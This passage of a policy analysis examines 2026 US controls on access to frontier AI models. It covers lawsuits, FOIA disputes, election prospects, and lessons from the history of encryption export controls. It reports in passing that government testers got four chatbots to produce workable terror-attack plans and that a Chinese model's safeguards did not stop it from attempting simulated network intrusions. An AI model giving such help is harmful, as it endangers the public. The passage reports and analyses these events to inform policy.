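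Legion could have tried to continue its lawsuit. A defendant normally can't end a suit by stopping the challenged conduct unless it is clear that the conduct won't recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the government as strictly as to anyone else. It let a man's suit over the No Fly List proceed even though the FBI had taken him off the list. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which is close to admitting that the conduct might recur. But Legion would have been paying for a ruling on a letter that no longer affected it, with a good chance of losing on the merits.

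### Earlier cases that ended the same way

The government has often withdrawn or moved a disputed control before a court could issue a final ruling. U.S. Ordnance, an arms manufacturer, sued the State Department over a policy of denying all the company's applications for export licences. It lost in the trial court and appealed. On 6 April 2007, with the appeal pending, the department wrote that it would end the policy in two weeks. On 4 May, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's decision (*United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State*, 2007). U.S. Ordnance got what it needed, but the larger question of whether such denials are subject to the APA remained unresolved for other exporters.

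Defense Distributed, which published computer files for 3D-printing guns, spent much longer in court. The State Department told it in 2013 that posting the files might have been an illegal export. The company sued in 2015, failed to get an injunction, and settled in 2018 on terms that would have let it publish. In a second suit, it asked for another injunction. Before the court ruled on that request, the State Department announced in 2021 that it no longer regulated the files. A rule written in 2020 but delayed by other litigation had moved them to the Commerce Department.

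In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the claims against the State Department. The judge presumed that the government was acting in good faith and noted that officials had been working on the transfer of export control to another agency since 2015, long before the suit. That explanation is convincing about motive, but the files were still under export control, now by an agency that was not a party to the case, and ten years had passed since the original warning.

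The TikTok and WeChat cases also ended as moot, but the plaintiffs in both disputes first won preliminary injunctions, as the law firm Thompson Hine recounts. In August 2020 President Trump had ordered a ban on certain transactions with the two Chinese apps, and Commerce drew up the details. Because of the injunctions, the bans never took full effect. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, and the plaintiffs dropped their suits that July and August.

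Those injunctions are encouraging for a company like Legion. The plaintiffs in the WeChat case were users of the app rather than its owner, and a judge in San Francisco found that their free speech claim raised serious questions. In the TikTok case, a judge of the Washington court where Legion later sued found that the ban probably violated IEEPA's protection of informational materials. However, the 2020 orders rested on IEEPA, which lacks ECRA's exemption from the APA. People also use TikTok and WeChat mainly to talk to each other, so it was easier to see what speech a ban would suppress.

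A preliminary injunction may be the most a challenger can realistically hope for. It is valuable because it keeps a product available during the months or years in which the government might change its mind. The government does not always do so, and Changji was still on the Entity List when the appeals court ruled against it.

### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic sued the government in 2026 over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon about limits on the use of Claude. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on civilian work. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another directly in the D.C. Circuit.

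In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and the four-page memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth had talked of using the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the designation became final, a senior Pentagon official told the company that the two sides were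 "very close" to a deal.

The due process ruling shows why a hearing is useful. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them, and could have explained this if asked. The government gave up the point during the lawsuit and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

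Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that this deference was not a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also rejected the argument that an injunction was unnecessary because the government had stopped enforcing the measures, noting that it was still defending them and would not rule out enforcing them again.

The only claim Anthropic lost completely in that ruling was its *ultra vires* claim. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the president had clearly exceeded his powers. This is a bad sign for anyone challenging an export control, because Anthropic won much of the rest under the APA, and those claims would not have been available against a letter from BIS. It would have had only its constitutional claims and the *ultra vires* claim that failed.

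The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the Pentagon and refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. The judges described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

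The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes. The statute in the San Francisco case requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation under that act, whatever Anthropic's motive.

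The judges also disagreed about the Constitution. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI, and that prompt notice with a chance to respond afterwards was enough. The majority required little evidence of danger. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence the model through updates and on past refusals that the company had since fixed. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

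The San Francisco injunction remains in force, but so does the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which military contractors must still comply with, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have brought the Pentagon back as a customer. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and a Pentagon official said in June that it was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's systems, MeriTalk reports.

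Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the two judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.

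The Washington ruling probably matters more for future disputes over access to a model, because trial judges in the court where Legion sued must follow the D.C. Circuit. But that ruling concerned what the Pentagon buys, and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Lin made this distinction when she treated the ban on contractors' civilian dealings as an exercise of sovereign power, and the June 12 directive was one too.

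A retaliation claim over the directive would have been weaker than the one Lin upheld. Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, but the officials who issued it already had Amazon's report, and Lutnick's letter did not criticise Anthropic's opinions. The government would escape liability if it could show it would have done the same to a developer it liked. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests it was worried about powerful models generally, though a request is much milder than a shutdown.

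### The fight over records

People who can't get a court to overturn the government's decisions can still try to find out what those decisions are. The exemption for export controls does not cover the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which is section 552 of Title 5. Anyone may request records under FOIA and sue if an agency refuses, so standing is hardly an issue.

Three days after Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the review framework would stay private, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy,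 *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The chief executive of Legion, the customer that had failed to get a ruling on the directive, supported the suit with a sworn statement (Rothrock, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it sent a list of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what is on the list:

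- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 emails and letters to AI laboratories, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

Even without the contents, the list shows that officials were clearing partners by name more than a month before they finished the framework, starting the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers proposed partners and officials approved them, which is closer to a veto than to the collaboration described in the executive order. The only record the government listed on legal authority is older than the order,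 so if it has a legal analysis of the finished framework, it did not list one.

The government cites several FOIA exemptions, including those for national security, confidential business information and internal deliberations. The business exemption plausibly covers customer lists. The deliberations exemption is a weaker basis for withholding the framework, because it generally protects advice given before a decision, not the policy an agency then applies. Officials also went through the framework with company staff in August, which makes it harder to call internal. But the government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, and judges seldom overrule a claim that material is properly classified. No ruling on the exemptions has been reported.

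Outside the courts, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), conceded that there might be good reasons to withhold parts of it. The request is modest, since developers could still learn roughly what to expect from a seven-page document with the sensitive lines blacked out. In the FOIA case, the administration said that it could not separate and release any part of any record.

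### Letters and private talks

Members of Congress have also relied mostly on letters, such as the June request to Lutnick for the evaluations behind the directive. A letter from a few members has no legal force. A committee can compel testimony and documents, but only if its majority agrees, and Republicans controlled both chambers. The head of BIS testified to a House committee in July, but the evaluations have not become public.

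The security executives' open letter could not force Commerce to act, but it made it harder for officials to argue that any defender would want the shutdown. Its influence is impossible to separate from that of the talks Anthropic was holding at the same time.

Private negotiation ended the directive. While Legion was in court, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. Judge Lin had granted Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon in 17 days, about as long as the June talks took, so speed alone doesn't explain why it preferred to negotiate. But ECRA's exemption made a second quick victory much less likely, and even after a win, Commerce could have written another letter with better reasons. Anthropic also needed officials' goodwill for both Fable 5 and its next model.

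Commerce had reasons to settle too. It got promises about future models that no court would have ordered, and it avoided a ruling on whether it could control access to a hosted model at all. Customers are not known to have taken part in the talks.

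## How long the gate lasts and what loosens it

Commerce withdrew the June 12 directive after 18 days, but in September Anthropic was still offering the newest Mythos only to organisations in the United States. How long the gate lasts therefore depends on what one measures: how long a single order stays in force, how long officials continue the practice behind it, how long they have the legal power to issue another order, or how long developers keep behaving differently.

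The June directive lasted 18 days, but the restriction on who may use Mythos outlasted it by at least two months. The practice of asking developers to let officials see a model before its public release was still in use in the autumn, when OpenAI put Astra through a review. The legal power comes from ECRA, which has no expiry date. No court has decided whether ECRA covers hosted models, because the only lawsuit ended when the directive did.

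This is why a withdrawn directive can still work as a threat, at least until a court rules against Commerce or a developer defies a request and nothing happens.

Commerce has also extended its legal claim since June. In mid-November BIS issued a rule restricting access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority under ECRA and a departure from its old advice on cloud services. It adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to impose such restrictions. The rule covers chips, so it does not settle the argument over models, but it shows that officials still think access can be controlled like an export.

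### The 2023 order's reporting duties

Two earlier executive controls on AI have ended. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training. They also had to give Commerce the results of their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They did not have to hand over the model or wait for an answer. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, just under 15 months later.

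By then the duties should have given officials some warning of what the largest developers were building, but there is no public sign that a report ever delayed or changed a launch. The voluntary testing agreements of August 2024 survived the repeal, although they went beyond the reporting duties. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public reporting.

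Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 order in January 2025 did not permanently end government oversight of frontier models. Less than 17 months later, he signed a new order that revived some of the old one's tasks and asked for access to the models themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the new order the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date.

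### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also contained the first export control on model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export the weights of models above a certain computing threshold to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies headquartered in a trusted group of states could store these weights, in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt.

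Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The department was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits on chips would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers, and seven Republican senators had made much the same argument to Lutnick in April.

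The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although the press release referred to a rescission and many people thought the rule was gone. A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the old rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. Commerce sent the White House a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It finally rescinded the rule in the November regulation on remote access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

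The control on weights was in the regulations for about 22 months, but Commerce never enforced it. By May 2025 it had achieved little beyond giving BIS a worked-out definition of which weights to control. Lutnick did not use that definition in June 2026, even though the control was still in the regulations.

| Control | Life of the order | The practice | The legal power | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
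| 2023 order's reporting duties | Under 15 months | Voluntary testing went on, and a broader review began in 2026 | The repeal left the underlying statute alone | No known change to a launch |
| AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights | About 22 months, never enforced | None began | ECRA, unchanged | Some legal caution |
| June 12 directive | 18 days | Requests and reviews continue | ECRA, untested in court | Mythos limited to US organisations in September |

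### What loosens a gate

Commercial cost ended the AI Diffusion Rule before it had a chance to work. It also shaped the executive order, whose review window shrank from 90 days to 30 after Trump objected in May. Companies can put a figure on lost sales within weeks, while officials can rarely point to an attack that a gate prevented, so commercial pressure usually favours loosening. In June, it also gave Anthropic, which was losing sales every day, good reason to make the promises that got its models back.

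Exempting favoured users loosens the gate for them but may help keep it closed to others, because once large companies and government agencies have access, the most influential users have less reason to complain. The events of June offer only weak support for this. Mythos, which came back through an exemption, was still restricted in September, while Fable 5, which had no exemption, was soon open to everyone again. But the two products had different safeguards, which could explain the difference just as well.

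The case for a gate weakens when customers can switch to a foreign model, because the restriction then hurts the domestic developer and protects little. David Sacks made a version of this argument in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, he said the United States could not risk slowing its developers down with excessive regulation.

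A new president can end an order in a day, as Trump did in January 2025. The next president cannot take office before January 2029 unless Trump leaves early, and might instead keep the power and use it differently. The Commerce Departments under Biden and Trump both used ECRA to control AI, even though the two presidents agreed on very little about it.

### How much of a lead a delay covers

Foreign availability, meaning people can get an equivalent outside the control's reach, limits what any gate can achieve. A simple calculation shows roughly how much.

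Suppose a new model has a lead of L days, meaning that no ungated equivalent is available until L days after its launch. A gate that delays access by d days keeps the model's abilities from people only until the delay ends or an equivalent arrives. The gate therefore protects for d days or L days, whichever is shorter, and covers at most d/L of the lead.

The June 12 directive lasted 18 days. If Anthropic's lead was seven months (about 213 days), the directive covered about 8% of it. If equally capable models were already public, there was no lead to protect, however long the directive lasted.

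A seven-month lag is a reasonable assumption for hacking, the ability that worried officials. In October, Barry of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on the group's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

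Open models are closer to closed models in general ability. Epoch AI estimated the average gap at four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. CAISI (2026) found a larger gap in April, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

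| Lead over open-weight models | GPT-5.6 preview (13 days) | June 12 directive (18 days) | Full 30-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 20% | 28% | 47% |
| 4 months (general ability, early 2026 average) | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| 7 months (hacking, October 2026) | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 5% | 7% | 12% |

These percentages would rise if open models caught up faster, because the same delay would take up more of a shorter lead. But officials would have fewer days left to protect.

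A model can score close to the best on general tests and still be far behind at hacking. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind at release. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres gave it 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into an attack, and it never gained full control of the target. The best models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The seven-month estimate is older than K3.1 Pro, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed since.

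The lead also depends on who wants the substitute. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few amateurs could run the model themselves, though they could pay a company that hosts it. Foreign military intelligence services, which Lutnick named as his concern, would have much less trouble running it.

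A rival's closed model can end the lead sooner. GPT-5.6, reportedly a model of similar ability, became available to everyone 30 days after Fable 5's launch, and 18 days is 60% of that 30-day lead. But the government also influenced GPT-5.6's release date, so it could have lengthened the lead by delaying that model further.

The formula assumes that the gate doesn't affect when the substitute arrives. If foreign developers train their models partly on an American model's answers, as Anthropic says some do, keeping that model offline may also delay the substitute. In that case, d/L would somewhat underestimate the gate's effect.

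### Why a short delay may still be worthwhile

A delay that covers 8% of a lead can prevent much more than 8% of the harm if people use the time well. Suppose a new model can find 600 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners get early access and repair 20 a day. During an 18-day delay, they would repair 360, or 60%, before attackers could use the model. If the owners were locked out too, the model would not help them repair any.

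In June the owners were locked out, so for the first two weeks no one was using either of Anthropic's models to repair software. Anthropic used the time to train the new classifier, but whether that justified the shutdown depends on how dangerous the bypass was. The GPT-5.6 preview was better designed for repairs because its partners could use the model while the public waited.

Security fixes take time to reach users after they are written, and that delay has become dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. A head start for defenders therefore has to be long enough for users to install the fixes, because a published fix may show attackers how to exploit the flaw in software that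 hasn't been updated.

### What hardens a gate

Habit has probably done the most so far to keep the gate in place. OpenAI grudgingly accepted the delay in June, but by September Altman was treating the review of Astra as routine. By then the company had people who knew the officials and a launch plan that allowed for their tests. There is also little public text that a court could strike down or a successor could formally revoke, although a president who lost interest could stop asking for reviews.

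Staff and tests outlast the orders that created them. If a later president abandons the review, the NSA's classified benchmark will still exist, and a successor could resume the review without starting from nothing. Congress has funded some of this work, setting aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI measurement in its 2026 spending package, according to *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But NIST's CAISI is small and has no permanent director, so it can do little to keep the review going.

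Industry support also helps the gate last, provided companies want the same gate that officials do. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, and the draft leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the launch of a dangerous model. If so, Anthropic's support for a statute would make the practice of review more durable but reduce officials' power to act on it.

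Incidents have changed policy faster than anything else. A demonstration of what a model could do, without any attack, was enough to shift the White House's position. Crowell & Moring recall that the White House had dismissed worries about AI safety as "hand-wringing", but began discussing what became the executive order with the industry shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By early May, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett was comparing the idea to the FDA's review of drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

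Another demonstration came in November, when GAO published covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four gave GAO's investigators information for a terrorist attack within 12 hours, and that outside experts judged the plans workable. Anthropic fairly objected that GAO had not measured how much the models added to what a person could find without them. OpenAI said Astra now refused the prompts that had produced its three worst answers. The tests support checking for a wider range of dangers more than they support the present gate, because the executive order's benchmark covers only hacking.

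Writing the gate into a statute would make it hardest to remove, because only Congress could repeal it. The statute could also limit how long individual orders last by giving them expiry dates, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. Under that version, the president's power would have been more secure, but the president would have had to justify each use of it.

### After the November 2026 elections

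Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January 2027. Trump keeps the executive branch for another two years, and with it the executive order, the framework and Commerce's export powers. The election therefore affects the chances of codification much more than it affects the gate itself.

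Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. To override a Trump veto, they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has favoured "self-policing" by the industry and resisted anything that might slow it down.

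Democrats are divided too. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes their disagreements over licensing, liability, taxes and whether AI companies should need a federal charter, as banks do. Congress has not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

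The FRONTIER Act looked the most promising in the summer because it had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte has not joined Lori Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking. The revised bill's easier requirements may attract some Republicans, but losing its best-known Republican supporter is a serious setback.

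For the MONITOR Act to become law, Trump would have to sign a mandatory requirement after a year of insisting that the review was voluntary, though the bill might otherwise seem acceptable to an administration that already reviews models. The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the bills, has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Trump sees AI as a race with China, so it will be hard to win his support for the bill's powers to limit how fast companies develop it.

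Of the four, the AI Kill Switch Act probably has the best chance of passing. It has sponsors from both parties, affects only the largest developers, and would let officials act only after an incident. Its supporters might also be able to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Members of both parties are already trying to add restrictions on chip exports to that bill. But the Act would do little to codify the review of new models, because it does not deal with who may use a model or when.

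A broader law is possible if each side wants part of it enough to accept the rest. The administration could get a clear emergency power over hosted models instead of relying on a disputed reading of export law. Democrats could get time limits, written reasons and reports to Congress. But Trump already has the power in practice, and no court has yet given him a reason to trade some of his freedom for legal certainty.

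Public opinion could change that calculation. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many may have had electricity bills in mind, since voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. National Law Review expects no comprehensive legislation to pass before the 2028 election unless there is a major incident. Congress has passed none of these bills in 2026, even after the events of June, which supports that forecast.

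Democrats can investigate much sooner than they can legislate. From January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas for the framework and for the evaluations behind the June 12 directive, which the administration has refused to publish. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, has said one of its first hearings will be on AI safety and that she may seek to require more rigorous testing. The administration could resist a subpoena in court for months, but officials would then have to defend their secrecy to a committee that can question them under oath.

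## The precedent of encryption export controls

Encryption is the closest earlier case of the US government licensing access to software. It is also a good guide to how long such controls can last, because officials began loosening them in 1983 and some are still in force.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all. For much of the 1990s, key length largely determined whether a company could easily sell an encryption product abroad.

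### Encryption on the munitions list

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled most encryption exports as munitions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee of 16 experts, gives the fullest account of how this worked. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that the public could reasonably debate the policy without seeing classified material.

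The committee thought the controls had two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, which would make foreign messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read. They also let the government learn about and influence what companies were building, since any company that wanted to export had to explain its product to officials.

Before 1983 every export of encryption needed an individual licence. Officials then added exemptions, and in 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association that mass-market programs with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce Department's easier rules. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter instead of a regulation, so it could change them without public comment.

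Products for banking could use keys of any length. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for stronger encryption too, but this practice was unwritten, and sellers often couldn't tell in advance whether a foreign customer would qualify.

For most other products, officials decided case by case. They had no deadline, could keep their reasons classified, and offered no independent appeal. Nearly every industry representative who spoke to the committee complained that the process was unpredictable. The NSA usually answered a formal application within a few weeks, but this was possible because it had already negotiated with the company over changes to the product, and the few weeks did not include those talks. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices and still had no answer, although its government contacts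 had told it that approval would be a formality.

The executive order's 30-day review could have the same problem. De Mooy points out that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when they run out.

By the mid-1990s, 40-bit keys were plainly too weak. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 computer. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried all 1.1 trillion possible keys in 15 days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, and the same machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

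The National Research Council therefore recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and raising the limit periodically. The advice to raise the limit soon proved sound when, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to break a 56-bit key in less than three days.

### What companies did

Many companies responded by selling weaker products to everyone. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but people abroad could download the version on its website, so it limited that version to encryption it could export. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT with 40-bit encryption worldwide, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace that component themselves.

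According to the National Research Council, writing two versions of a program was fairly cheap, but selling and supporting both was not. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had good reason to build a single product that would pass export review. A control aimed at foreigners therefore weakened security for Americans, who could legally buy encryption of any strength. Americans similarly lost access to Fable 5 because of the June 12 directive.

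Some companies went further than the rules required. One removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the exempt ones that checked users' identities. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

Others moved some of the work abroad. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell the program. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, possibly stronger than anything RSA could easily export. When Commerce took over the controls in late 1996, it restricted the technical help Americans could give foreigners developing controlled encryption.

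Printing the code was one way round the controls. Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested the regulations by asking officials to rule on a textbook containing complete encryption programs and a diskette with the same programs. In 1994 they ruled that the book could leave the country freely but that the diskette needed a licence as a defence article. Commerce later kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict scannable code, according to *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS. In 1997 the makers of PGP, a program for encrypting email, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

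### The security cost in 2015

To qualify for easy export in the early 1990s, a program had to limit the length of the key that encrypted the message, and limit the longer public key that protected that key to 512 bits. Developers built this "export-grade" encryption into browsers and web servers, and many left it there for compatibility after the government allowed stronger exports.

In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these leftovers. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick a browser and a website into using 512-bit export-grade keys, even though both supported much stronger ones. By then, computers could break 512-bit keys quickly enough for the attacker to read or alter the traffic.

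It isn't known how often criminals or spies used these flaws before researchers found them. Developers also deserve some of the blame, since nobody made them keep the old code for 15 years. But without the export limits, developers would have had much less reason to write it.

### From the State Department to Commerce

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered the Commerce Department to take over export controls on most commercial encryption. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the market's importance to the American economy.

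Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to develop or market products with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. A company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and Commerce reviewed its progress every six months. The government used export permission to influence what companies would build next. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did something similar in June 2026 when he ended the restrictions on Anthropic in return for promises that also covered future models.

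*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) also made it harder for companies to argue that the controls were pointless because similar products were available abroad. Officials could consider foreign availability but did not have to loosen the controls because of it. The order stated that courts could not review foreign availability without exposing classified information.

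### The liberalisation of 2000

The government announced a much looser policy on 16 September 1999 and put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. They could start selling 30 days after filing a complete review request unless officials told them otherwise. They could also sell widely sold retail products to foreign governments. Someone who put free source code online only had to email the government its location or a copy.

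The Bureau of Export Administration described the review as a way to classify products, not to delay or deny sales, and companies could appeal a classification. Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits. In October 2000, the bureau also dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Norway.

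Ten years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) let companies export most mass-market products as soon as they had registered electronically, provided they reported their exports each year.

### What remains

Today's main rule is a licence exception, a standing permission to make exports that would otherwise need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out who can use it. For most products, a company classifies the product itself, exports immediately and reports later.

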